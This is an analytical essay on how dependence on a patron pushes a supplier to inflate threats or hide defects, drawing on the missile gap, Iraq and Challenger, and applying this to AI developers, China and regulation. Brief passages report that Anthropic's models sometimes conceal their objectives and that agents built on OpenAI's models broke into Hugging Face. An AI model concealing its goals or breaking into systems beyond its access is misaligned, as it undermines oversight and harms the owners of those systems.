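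Not all clients behave as the model predicts. Political Violence at a Glance's *Security Aid and the Counterterrorism Racket* (2015) compares Yemen, where American aid surged after the bombing of the USS Cole in 2000, with Indonesia, where it grew after the Bali bombing of 2002. Indonesia's democratic government nearly eliminated transnational terrorism in the country, while al-Qaeda's local branch in Yemen controlled almost the whole southern half of the country by 2015. The comparison shows that a client can accept aid and still nearly eliminate the threat it was given to fight, but it can't show why Indonesia succeeded, because the two governments faced different enemies.

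### Budgets that grow with the danger

A government agency is also a client, since it depends on a legislature for its budget. Niskanen complained in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* that economics had no theory of what a self-interested bureaucrat would maximise, and he supplied one in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He assumed that agencies want the largest budget they can get, and concluded that most are too large and exploit their sponsors. Miller and Moe explain that this result depends on the agency having an effective monopoly of information about the true cost of its services.

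Suppose a legislature values a first naval patrol at $19 million and each further patrol at $2 million less than the one before. Each patrol costs $12 million. The legislature would do best to buy four, which are worth $64 million and cost $48 million. But if only the navy knows the cost, the navy can offer eight patrols for $96 million or none at all. Eight patrols are worth exactly $96 million to the legislature, so it has no reason to refuse. The navy gets twice the budget it would get for four patrols, and the legislature is no better off than if it had bought nothing.

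This navy hides its costs, but it could do better by also exaggerating the enemy threat. If it convinced the legislature that each patrol was worth $4 million more than it really was, it could sell twelve patrols worth $96 million for $144 million.

The evidence for budget-maximising agencies is weak. *Budget-Maximizing Governmental Agencies* (1981) presented the first direct tests and found that existing research did not support its predictions about the demand for public services or for public-sector labour. Conybeare's *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* objected that the budget-maximising result holds only if the agency can charge its sponsor the full value of every unit, as the navy does here. A legislature that could buy four patrols at a fixed price, or hire someone else, would not have to pay full value.

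Niskanen later recognized other motives. The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013) notes that in 1975 he allowed for bureaucrats caring about income and perquisites as well as budgets. By 1991 he accepted that some were zealots for their agency's work, and he called himself a zealot for efficiency during his own time in government. A zealot may ask for a larger navy than the country needs because he sincerely believes an attack is imminent.

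### Why open debate may not correct the exaggeration

In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, Kaufmann (2004) asked why journalists, rival experts and opposition politicians failed to expose inflated threat claims before the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. He counted a claim as inflated if it went beyond what disinterested experts find plausible, applied a double standard to evidence, or relied on circular reasoning. He also looked for a pattern of worst-case claims about largely unrelated questions. Outsiders can often apply these tests without seeing the speaker's internal files.

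Kaufmann gave five reasons for the failure. The Bush administration changed the question from whether the United States could contain Saddam Hussein within his region to whether he would attack Americans directly. It controlled the intelligence, and in October 2002 it released part of an official estimate while keeping 40 caveats and dissents secret. The president also had more authority than outside experts. The press and the opposition did little to resist. None of the more than 130 members of Congress who attended hearings that summer and autumn questioned the administration's claims about Hussein's intentions or a nuclear threat. In two weeks of television news about Iraq in early 2003, 4% of the 393 sources quoted were Americans expressing scepticism. Finally, the attacks of September 11 had left the public frightened. Kaufmann thought that every reason except this fear was part of the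 structure of American politics, so similar failures could happen again.

Other scholars disagree about the causes. *Militarized Patriotism* (2007) argues that neither presidential power nor public fear explains the case. Krebs and Kaufmann (2005), in *Selling the Market Short?*, offered competing explanations. A later volume that Thrall helped to edit compared four families of theory and found no neat consensus on why the threat inflation had worked.

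In Kaufmann's case the government misled the public. A client that exaggerates a threat misleads the government, or helps it mislead others, but it can benefit from the same weaknesses. It often has evidence that critics can't see, and few people have a strong reason to check its claims. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* argues that American power spreads the costs of an expansive foreign policy and concentrates its benefits on groups that then promote themselves by inflating threats. A needless $1 billion weapons programme would cost each of 130 million households less than $8, too little to justify writing to Congress, but the contractor would receive $1 billion.

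### When exaggeration pays, and when silence does

Suppose a contract pays a client 10 while the patron rates a threat as high, and 2 when the patron rates it as low. The client knows the threat is low. If it tells the truth, it gets 2. If it calls the threat high, it gets 10 unless somebody exposes it, which happens with probability q. If exposed, the client gets only 2 and loses a further 24 through penalties and lost trust. The expected payoff from exaggerating is 10(1 − q) + (2 − 24)q, or 10 − 32q, which is more than 2 when q is below 0.25. If the client could keep the 10 even after exposure, the limit would rise to about 0.33.

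Now suppose the bad news concerns the client's own product. The contract pays 10 unless the patron learns of a defect, so a client that reports one gets nothing. A client that stays silent gets 10 unless somebody exposes the defect, in which case it loses the 10 and pays the same penalty of 24. The expected payoff from silence is 10 − 34q, so the client does better by staying silent if q is below 0.29.

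A client that depends more on the patron is more tempted to exaggerate in both cases. In the table, the full payment rises while the low-threat payment stays at 2 and the penalty at 24.

| Full payment | Exaggerating the threat pays if q is below | Hiding the defect pays if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

This suggests that a supplier that depends on a contract would exaggerate the threat the contract addresses and play down defects in what it supplies. This prediction is an inference from the models, and Fearon, Bapat and Niskanen do not state it. *Economic Sanctions, Transnational Terrorism, and the Incentive to Misrepresent* (Bapat, De la Calle and Hinkkainen, 2016) offers a parallel to playing down defects. If a policy punishes states that sponsor terrorists but cooperates with states that merely host them, sponsors have a reason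 to pose as hosts, since outsiders often can't tell the two apart. In a better-known case of a supplier playing down a fault, a contractor's managers overrode their engineers' objections to the 1986 Challenger launch.

The two kinds of claim won't be equally likely to be exposed as false. A warning about a rival's secret programme may take years to disprove, whereas a faulty product can fail in front of the customer. But the customer would still have to show that the supplier knew about the fault. Some contracts also combine the two kinds of claim. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements pay developers to forecast the risks of their own upcoming models, and an alarming forecast could win a developer more work on safeguards or lose it a sale. One can't predict which without knowing how the buyer will respond to the forecast.

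### The missile gap

The "missile gap" is a real test case for the first half of the prediction. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, many Americans feared a Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles. In 1958 American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could have about 500 by 1961 or 1962. By 1960 the agencies openly disagreed. The Air Force projected about 200 for the middle of 1961, the CIA about 150, and the Army and Navy about 50. In September 1961, a new estimate that drew on photographs from the first spy satellites put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25. Historians now usually say that only about four were operational.

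Several parties gained from the high estimates of Soviet missile numbers. The Air Force wanted money for missiles and bombers, and the firms that built them stood to sell more. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and won the presidency. Within weeks of taking office, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters there was no gap, but the administration still ordered many more missiles.

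The services' estimates matched their interests. The Air Force, which would have received most of the new money, gave the highest number, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, gave the lowest. But the CIA would not have operated any of the missiles, and its projection was three times that of the Army and Navy. Even the Army and Navy's projection was far too high, so budgets can help explain why the agencies disagreed, but not why they all overestimated.

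The shared error had other likely causes. The early estimates relied heavily on what Soviet factories could have built, because American spy planes had photographed only part of the country. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also boasted about his missiles to win concessions, much as Fearon's theory predicts. An analyst who believed him, and who remembered that Sputnik had surprised Americans, could overestimate the threat without thinking about the budget. The episode therefore only partly supports the first half of the prediction. It doesn't test the second half, because the argument was about Soviet weapons, not faults in American ones.

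### Patrons who discount, remember or welcome a warning

Patrons know that clients can gain from exaggerating, so they can discount warnings. In the contract example, a patron that half believes every warning might pay 6 instead of 10 when a client reports a high threat. The client would then gain from exaggerating only if q were below 0.14. But a client that truthfully reports a high threat would also get 6 instead of 10.

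Discounting can also lead a listener to ignore a true warning. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. German leaders knew that Russia had a reason to sound tougher than it was, and Germany's foreign secretary, Jagow, had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia did fight, and Fearon uses the episode to show how incentives to misrepresent make honest statements hard to believe.

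Repeated dealing gives patrons another defence, because a client caught exaggerating may lose future business. Fearon accepts that reputation can make announcements believable if the parties meet often enough in similar circumstances. Suppose the contract runs for ten years. A client exposed for exaggerating in the first year would also lose the 2 it could honestly earn in each of the other nine, or 18 in total, so exaggeration is worthwhile only if q is below 0.16. This defence works only if the truth comes out while the relationship lasts. A client that warns about what a rival will be able to do in fifteen years could collect all ten years of income before anyone can check the warning.

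A client in a long relationship also has more money to lose by admitting a defect. If an honest report would end a ten-year contract worth 100 in total, the client profits from hiding the defect as long as q is below 0.81, even if exposure would cost it all of those payments. Repeated dealing may therefore discourage clients from exaggerating a threat but encourage them to stay quiet about defects in their products.

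Both defences assume that the patron wants the truth, but a patron may want an inflated threat to persuade someone else. *War in Iraq* (Freedman, 2004) describes a long tradition of governments overstating dangers to prepare the public for sacrifice. Kaufmann gives the example of the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that stood to benefit if the United States overthrew Saddam Hussein. The US government paid the group for intelligence from defectors. Analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency repeatedly warned that these sources were unreliable. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld then set up an office that was willing to validate the defectors' claims.

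The exiles had little reason to fear exposure by officials who wanted their stories to be true. In the contract example, a patron that welcomes exaggeration lowers q and may even turn the penalty into a reward. Bapat's donor, which tolerates an unfinished war because it dislikes the alternative, is a milder case. How much a client exaggerates will therefore depend partly on what it thinks the patron wants to hear.

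### People who believe what suits their role

So far, the client has known the truth and chosen what to say. In *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (1993), Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues tested whether a person's role can change what he believes. They gave pairs of students the same file on a real lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before they bargained over a settlement for small sums of real money, each student privately guessed what a judge who had read the same file awarded, and said what settlement would be fair. Close guesses earned a bonus.

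Students couldn't gain in the bargaining by skewing their guesses, because the other side didn't see them. But those playing the motorcyclist guessed about $14,500 higher on average than those playing the driver, and their idea of a fair settlement was about $17,700 higher. Pairs whose guesses were far apart were less likely to settle.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews this experiment and several that followed. In one, some pairs of students learned their roles before reading the file and others afterwards. When students learned their roles first, the guesses within a pair differed by about $18,600, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles afterwards, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% failed to settle. Since both groups read the same pages, the difference suggests that people weigh evidence differently once they know which side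 they are on.

Telling students about the bias didn't narrow the gap, but making them list the weaknesses of their own case reduced the gap from about $21,800 to $4,700. The share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. A similar bias appeared outside the laboratory, among teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. When each side named the districts it considered comparable to its own, average salaries were $711 higher on the union's list than on the board's.

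Students who guess an award after playing a role for an hour differ from engineers who estimate the danger of a technology they have worked with for years. Long experience might make an expert more accurate. But someone who has spent a career at a company has much more at stake than a student playing for a few dollars, and nearly always knew which side he was on before he saw the evidence.

A client's warning can therefore be biased without being a lie. An executive who has read his company's evidence selectively may give a sincere warning that is still threat inflation. He may be just as sincere when he tells a customer that a worrying test result was a fluke. Stiffer penalties would do little to change either statement, because he believes what he is saying and doesn't expect to be exposed.

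## How could dependence lead AI developers to overstate risk?

Critics describe three ways AI developers can profit from exaggerating a danger. A company can point to a foreign rival and sell the government the means to keep up. It can call its own model dangerous so that buyers and investors conclude it is powerful. Or it can use public alarm to win rules that its competitors cannot afford to follow.

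A share price, a law and a contract depend on different people's decisions, and only some of the gains come from government customers. Critics often don't separate these gains. For example, Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, moves in a single sentence from the $1.5 trillion valuation at which Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 to the regulation that Amodei wants.

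| What the developer claims | Who has to believe it | What the developer could gain | Does the gain come from government contracts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is catching up | Officials and legislators | Spending on AI, or lighter rules | The spending does; the lighter rules don't |
| Our model is dangerously capable | Customers and investors | Sales, or a higher share price | Only if the customer is a government |
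| AI is dangerous and needs strict rules | Legislators | Rules that hold competitors back | No |

### Selling protection from China

On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump returned to office, Scale AI bought a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post with the message "America must win the AI war". Scale sells images and text that people have labelled so that models can learn from them. It supplies frontier developers and the military but is not a frontier developer itself.

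Scale had used similar language with military customers a year earlier. In March 2024 it presented at a training course for US Special Operations Command staff, and the contractor that ran the course left the slides where Google could index them. Poulson reports in *Your AI is Your Rifle* that one slide read "Do you have an AI ammo factory?" and described labelled datasets as the "ammo" for "AI wars". Scale offered to supply a "data engine" for AI programmes across the Department of Defense. It told the audience that 300 specialists in St Louis were already labelling tens of thousands of satellite and radar images a week for the military and intelligence agencies. Asked for comment, Scale told Poulson that it was proud to help the department adopt AI responsibly.

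Comparing data to ammunition suits a company that sells data, because armies use up ammunition and have to buy more. Officials who think they are in an AI war will expect to keep buying data until it ends, whereas officials who see ordinary commercial competition might buy some for a particular project and stop. The slogan is weak evidence of threat inflation, because nobody can check whether an "AI war" exists. Claims about what Chinese companies can do are easier to test.

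Two days after the advertisement appeared, Alexandr Wang, then Scale's chief executive, said in a television interview that the best model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was roughly level with the best American ones. There was some support for this, as DeepSeek had just released its R1 model, which scored about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several published tests of mathematics and programming. Amodei thought the gap was wider. He wrote that month that DeepSeek's previous model had come close to American models that were seven to ten months older. He also had a request for the government, to tighten controls on chip exports to China.

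His estimate has hardly changed since. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Amodei estimated that the best American developers were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If his estimates can be trusted, the claim that China is close behind looks fairly accurate for both 2025 and now. It is unclear whether the later estimate served his interests, because a short lead made Anthropic's decision to delay its next model look like a larger sacrifice but also made the slowdown he was proposing look riskier.

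The American lead over China looks much larger when measured in computing power than in months. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises an argument by the blogger Scott Alexander that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, and that Chinese companies plan to follow closely and concentrate on applications. A company can therefore, without saying anything false, cite the lead in months if it wants a subsidy or the lead in computing power if it wants to calm people down.

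Developers have also cited China when asking for things other than money. In March 2025 companies sent the White House their suggestions for a national AI plan. OpenAI warned that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". It asked for relief from state AI laws, freedom to train models on copyrighted material, and faster federal purchasing of AI. Anthropic also cited competition with China, but asked for stricter export controls, far more electricity for data centres and more government testing of models. Of these requests, only the one for faster purchasing concerned government contracts.

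OpenAI's description of the lead was defensible, although Amodei's two estimates give little sign that it has narrowed since. It is more doubtful that a narrow lead justifies lighter regulation. Alexander estimates that safety rules would add at most 1–2% to the cost of training a model, which is small compared with a tenfold advantage in computing power. But his estimate leaves out delay, and a rule that held up every American model for a year could eliminate the lead. A developer seeking lighter regulation could therefore describe China accurately and still overstate the threat, by exaggerating how much a particular rule would help China.

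Sometimes a supplier profits from a threat that others have exaggerated. In February 2023 a US Air Force jet shot down a Chinese balloon that the defence secretary said was trying to spy on strategic sites. The founder of a small company called Synthetaic found the balloon in satellite images by giving his software a hand-drawn sketch of what to look for, and the discovery made the company well known. That August, Microsoft demonstrated the software at an Air Force conference, and Synthetaic began a short Air Force contract the same day. A few weeks later, the most senior US general said that the balloon had collected no intelligence. Poulson calls the original allegations "apparently overblown", though the balloon may still have been sent to spy.

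A supplier may not need to persuade the Pentagon that China is a danger, because the Pentagon already calls China its "top pacing challenge". Accrete, one of the firms that presented at the March 2024 course, was selling software to map the Chinese government's influence on American supply chains. It may have been repeating the Pentagon's own view, which can help sell software but gives the Pentagon no new information about the danger.

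### Danger as an advertisement

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, saying that people might use it to produce deceptive text on a large scale. It released the full version that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Critics have cited the episode ever since as an example of a company using claims of danger for publicity. Anthropic drew similar suspicion in April 2026, when it kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability. Outsiders have since tested that ability.

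AI developers could supposedly advertise their models by warning that they are dangerous. Customers can't easily judge a model before using it, and a company that calls its product excellent sounds like every other company. If it says the product is too dangerous to sell, people may infer that it is excellent and repeat the story for free. Alexander (2026) describes and rejects this charge in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. According to the charge, people will reason that an AI clever enough to wipe out humanity should be able to handle a company's paperwork.

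A buyer can infer a model's usefulness from its danger only if both come from the same ability. Hacking is the clearest case, because a model that can find weaknesses in a bank's software can help attackers exploit them or help the bank fix them. A developer that exaggerated this danger to the Pentagon would also be exaggerating the quality of a product that the Pentagon's cyber units might buy, so in this case government contracts do give it a motive to overstate risk.

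Other dangers would put buyers off. Anthropic, for example, told investors that its models sometimes conceal their objectives. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former adviser on AI, wrote afterwards that the market already punishes models that behave unpredictably and that it was "simply good business" to give up some power for reliability, in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). If he is right, developers have a commercial reason to make their models safer, but also to play down how unreliable they are.

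The wish to attract investors could give an AI developer a motive to exaggerate risk even if it had no government customers. An investor who hears that AI could transform or destroy the world may decide to buy a stake in it. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* says that Anthropic's warnings could help hype its share listing, though it also says that most people in the field who issue such warnings believe them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was calling for a slower race while winning it, and while preparing to list its shares with a claim that its potential market was worth $30 trillion.

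Writing for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decision-making, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that AI executives talk about future catastrophe to draw attention away from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. He compares them to tobacco companies, which fought regulation by asking for more research into the harm their product was doing. In his view, AI companies fight regulation by pointing to harm that their products might do one day, and by suggesting that only they can prevent it.

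Kayser-Bril's main evidence is from 2023. In March, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and others called for a pause in training the most powerful models. Kayser-Bril says none of the executives who signed the call went on to pause. Musk had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, that month. In May, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement about the risk of extinction. By September, the president of the European Commission was repeating the statement's words and praising the industry's voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril says she was pushing to weaken much of the Act a few months later.

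The sequence is suggestive but doesn't show that one event caused the next. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic hadn't signed the call for a pause, so they broke no promise by not pausing. The EU's 2024 Act also placed extra duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, including a duty to assess catastrophic risks, which would be an odd result if the warnings had been a successful diversion. Kayser-Bril points out that even the nuclear industry, whose accidents can be catastrophic, always played its risks down. He treats this as a sign of how novel the AI companies' strategy is, but it could equally be a sign that the strategy doesn't work and that the people giving these warnings mean them.

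### Rules that rivals cannot afford

Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules to serve the firms they should restrain. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never let a new company compete with the major airlines. An AI law that requires audits could also protect the leading developers, because an audit may cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one.

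Suppose complying with a new law cost every developer $50 million a year. Anthropic would pay about 0.1% of its annualised revenue as of May 2026, while a start-up with sales of $25 million would pay twice its revenue. If the law kept out one competitor that would have taken 1% of Anthropic's sales, Anthropic would keep $470 million a year in revenue. A developer in this position gains from any exaggeration of risk that helps the law pass.

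Sacks has made this accusation for longer than anyone else of similar influence. Freedom Bunker traces it to a podcast in May 2025, when he was still at the White House. He said that mass unemployment and loss of control over AI were "legitimate things to worry about", but that Anthropic was hyping them beyond the evidence and had an agenda. He also overstated Amodei's prediction, describing it as the loss of half of white-collar jobs when Amodei had spoken of half of entry-level white-collar jobs. In October 2025 he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was damaging American start-ups.

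Amodei answered that Anthropic had supported a Californian law, SB 53, whose main requirements applied only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them. The exemption is a good answer to the complaint about start-ups, but it moves the barrier to competition to the revenue threshold. In the example above, a developer that grew to $600 million in sales would suddenly owe 8% of its revenue. The exemption also doesn't help large competitors. Townhall argues that Meta has the most to lose from a federal approval process, because Anthropic and OpenAI cannot buy or outspend its freely downloadable models.

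The argument intensified in September 2026, when Amodei called on developers to slow down together in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought accusations of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". Sacks replied that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked. He wrote that slowing down would earn them goodwill, but that if they made their preferred rules a condition of it, everyone would know they were after regulatory capture.

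A company could sincerely want to slow down and still decline to do it alone. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would accept a slower pace if it could be sure that the others wouldn't take advantage. A law limiting the pace for everyone would give them that assurance. It might also secure the leading companies' position, so both a sincere developer and a strategic one would ask for it.

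At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, compulsory testing, outside evaluators with nearly as much access as employees, a limit on using AI to build better AI, and a brake on the most capable models until safety catches up. The limit would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wanted the law to apply only to frontier developers. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and now waited 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on future ones.

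Anthropic had therefore done some of what Sacks asked for in September, though 14 days is far shorter than the wait it wants the law to require. Amodei also called the measures experiments rather than permanent commitments. Sacks still objected, writing that "the regulatory capture could not be more obvious" and asking whether Amodei knew what his own lobbyists had been pushing for.

He may have meant a draft bill that had leaked earlier that autumn. According to thezvi's newsletter *AI #191*, Anthropic had been taking the draft round Congress, and it resembled another bill, the FRONTIER Act, but was weaker. A gap between what an executive says in public and what his lobbyists request in private is good evidence of strategic speech, but this gap doesn't fit well with the theory that the company wanted to crush its competitors with expensive rules. A company with that aim would presumably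 ask for stronger rules, unless the weak parts of the draft happened to favour Anthropic. A company that wanted credit for its warnings without the inconvenience of strict rules might lobby for a weaker bill.

Amodei's November essay addresses one of the more specific complaints about his September essay. Townhall had objected that the September essay called for audits, which would cost a large company little, but left out product liability, which would cost a company more the more harm it did. In passages quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wrote that obeying the new law should not protect a developer from lawsuits, and that states should remain free to set stricter rules in most areas. Both positions would leave Anthropic more exposed than a company seeking shelter from regulation would want to be, but they have no financial consequences for Anthropic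 until its lobbyists support them too.

Sacks also objects that METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and that Amodei named as a possible evaluator, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Shared donors and friendships are a good reason for somebody other than Anthropic to choose the evaluators, but friends of the company would be more likely to understate the danger of its models than to exaggerate it.

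A developer could have all of these motives without selling anything to a government, because the gain would be an advantage over competitors. The accusers also have interests. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) argues that much of the talk of a safety "psyop" comes from industry insiders who would profit if AI stayed unregulated. Johnston also accepts that well-funded groups are promoting the warnings. A listener who discounts Amodei's warnings because Amodei owns part of an AI company should discount a technology investor's reassurance for a similar reason.

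### Would a fear campaign defeat itself?

Alexander thinks the accusations are plainly false. He writes that the people now running these companies gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote, and that such corporate plots would be "incredibly dumb". A company that convinces people its product might kill them gives the government a reason to restrict the product and the public a reason to hate the company.

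Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that within hours of Amodei's November essay, Representative Greg Casar responded by promoting a bill, written with Senator Bernie Sanders, to outlaw superintelligent AI. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," Casar wrote, although Amodei had asked only for a slowdown. In September, AI stocks had fallen after several companies' leaders endorsed a slowdown. Martin concluded that the stock market gave developers a strong incentive not to slow down, even if they sincerely believed that they should.

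In November, by contrast, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading after Amodei published his proposals and announced the delay, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) cites in *AI*. If the $1.5 trillion valuation corresponded to the offer price of $83 a share, the rise added roughly $130 billion to the company's value. Calling for restrictions didn't visibly hurt Anthropic, but one morning's trading is weak evidence, and other news may have moved the price. Investors may also have doubted that Congress would act, or thought that a law would protect Anthropic's position.

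Fear can also hurt the industry while benefiting the company that spreads it. Suppose a frightening announcement brings one developer $1 billion in extra profit, but carries a 10% chance of a new restriction that would cost each of four developers $8 billion. The expected cost to each developer is $800 million, so the one that makes the announcement gains $200 million on average, while the four together lose $2.2 billion. Alexander's argument would apply if the developers decided as a group, but it may not apply to a developer deciding alone. The profit may also come well before any restriction, since a share listing has a known date and Congress may take years to pass a law.

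Alexander's argument is strongest against the idea of an industry-wide conspiracy to frighten people about the industry's own products. Someone who misjudged such a plan might still be tempted to try it, even if it would fail. And without following any plan, an executive might come to believe an exaggerated danger because it suits his role, much as the students in the lawsuit experiment did.

This argument is much weaker when applied to warnings about China. An official who believes that China is about to overtake the United States may spend more on American AI, relax the rules for American developers or stop Chinese companies from buying advanced chips. A developer could therefore benefit from exaggerating this danger, and few people would want to ban its product in response, because public hostility would fall on China.

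Such a warning can still hurt the company that gives it. Chip-makers lose sales when the government tightens export controls, and an official who worries about Chinese spies may decide that a developer's models need stricter guarding. Security restrictions can become expensive, as with the Commerce Department's June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. But a ban on building the technology would cost companies much more.

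A warning about China can also protect a developer from the backlash to its other warnings. In the essay where he asked for a speed limit, Amodei also called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His other reasons were the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every country. If he would, the rivalry with China is his main reason for opposing a pause, and any exaggeration of that rivalry would help keep Anthropic in business.

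## How could dependence lead developers to understate risk?

Warning about China may help a developer sell its models to the military, but the developer may lose the sale if it warns that the models are unreliable.

A supplier can play down its product's faults to win or keep a contract. The buyer can also discourage candour by rebuking or dropping suppliers who bring bad news. If the work is secret, a supplier may be able to report a fault to the buyer but not to anyone else. A supplier can also relax its own safety standards to fit what the buyer wants. It then has less to warn about, because results it once treated as failures now count as passes.

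Outsiders rarely see this. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is an exception, because a public inquiry questioned both the supplier and the customer.

### The night before the Challenger launch

Morton Thiokol built the solid-fuel rocket motors that lifted the space shuttle. Rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints between each motor's segments against hot gas. On 27 January 1986, with a launch due the next morning, forecasters in Florida expected about 26°F (−3°C) at lift-off. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and more soot had leaked past the seals on that flight than on any other.

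The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, reconstructed the evening from testimony. At 8.45 pm, Thiokol's engineers in Utah began a conference call with NASA officials in Florida and at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the motors. Roger Boisjoly, a specialist in the seals, explained that cold, hard rubber would fill a gap slowly, like a brick pushed into a crack instead of a sponge. He couldn't say how likely a failure was. When someone pointed out that soot had also passed a seal on a flight launched at 75°F, Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had leaked much more. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F.

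George Hardy at Marshall said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran NASA's booster project, challenged the engineers' reading of the data. He later accepted that he had probably also complained that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch and that the shuttle might not fly until April. He may have said this only to the people with him in Florida. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty.

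During the break Jerald Mason, a senior vice-president, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, showed the managers a sketch of the joint and photographs of the soot, but stopped when they saw they were not persuading them. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Mason asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers then agreed to recommend the launch, and at about 11 pm they told NASA that the evidence on temperature was inconclusive. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, nobody answered.

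The launch director and the head of the shuttle programme testified that they had never heard about Thiokol's objection. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views "in order to accommodate a major customer". Lund said instead that Thiokol had always had to prove to NASA that its motors were ready to fly, but that evening the managers came to think they had to prove the motors weren't ready, and they couldn't. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that nobody could have proved that the seals would fail, since five of them held even on the day of the disaster.

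A buyer can block a warning by demanding more certainty than the evidence allows, without asking anyone to keep quiet. AI developers would be especially vulnerable to this because they can rarely prove that a model will misbehave in conditions they haven't tested.

### What Thiokol stood to lose

Thiokol had been the only supplier of the space shuttle's booster motors since 1973. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA, Thiokol in Contract Talks at Time of Blast*, analysts estimated that NASA brought the company $300 million to $400 million a year, and the two were negotiating the next contract when Challenger launched. That contract would have covered 120 to 180 motors, according to *NASA's Procurement of Solid Rocket Booster Motors* (1986), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. NASA had also just announced that it wanted a second supplier. The newspaper dates the announcement to late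 December, while GAO dates it to 21 January, a week before the launch. A NASA official said Thiokol was "not pleased" and that the prospect of competition had helped bring down its price.

A teaching case from the Online Ethics Center attributes the reversal to fear of losing this monopoly. The timing makes that plausible, but Thiokol denied it. Its spokesman said that no other company could make the motors and that a competitor would need at least five years to start taking its business. NASA also planned to reserve at least half of the following order for Thiokol.

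GAO worried more about NASA's dependence on Thiokol. A government with only one supplier can't easily threaten to switch, so the supplier may have little reason to find and correct its faults. A study reported by the Los Angeles Times (1986) found that NASA had never penalised Thiokol for the boosters' repeated problems, and that the company was still eligible for an incentive fee of about $75 million. According to a later GAO report, the contract did let NASA cut the fee by $10 million for a failed mission.

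A disaster could cost Thiokol far more than that. Suppose a disaster would cost it a year of NASA revenue, about $350 million, while refusing to approve the launch would annoy NASA and cost Thiokol $10 million in the negotiations. Approving the launch would then make commercial sense only if the managers put the chance of disaster below about 3%. So the wish to please a customer can explain their reversal only if they also believed that the launch would probably be safe.

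### Mistake or misconduct?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger case because the Commission's report made it look like misconduct by "amoral, calculating managers", as she told Columbia Magazine in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She changed her mind after reading NASA's documents. She explains in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) that the managers whom the Commission accused of breaking NASA's rules had followed them.

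In Vaughan's account, the decision began years before the conference call. Boosters often came back damaged. Each time, engineers and managers treated the damage as a new danger, studied it, and then classed it as acceptable. Each decision looked reasonable on its own, but together they steadily raised the amount of damage people would tolerate. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance.

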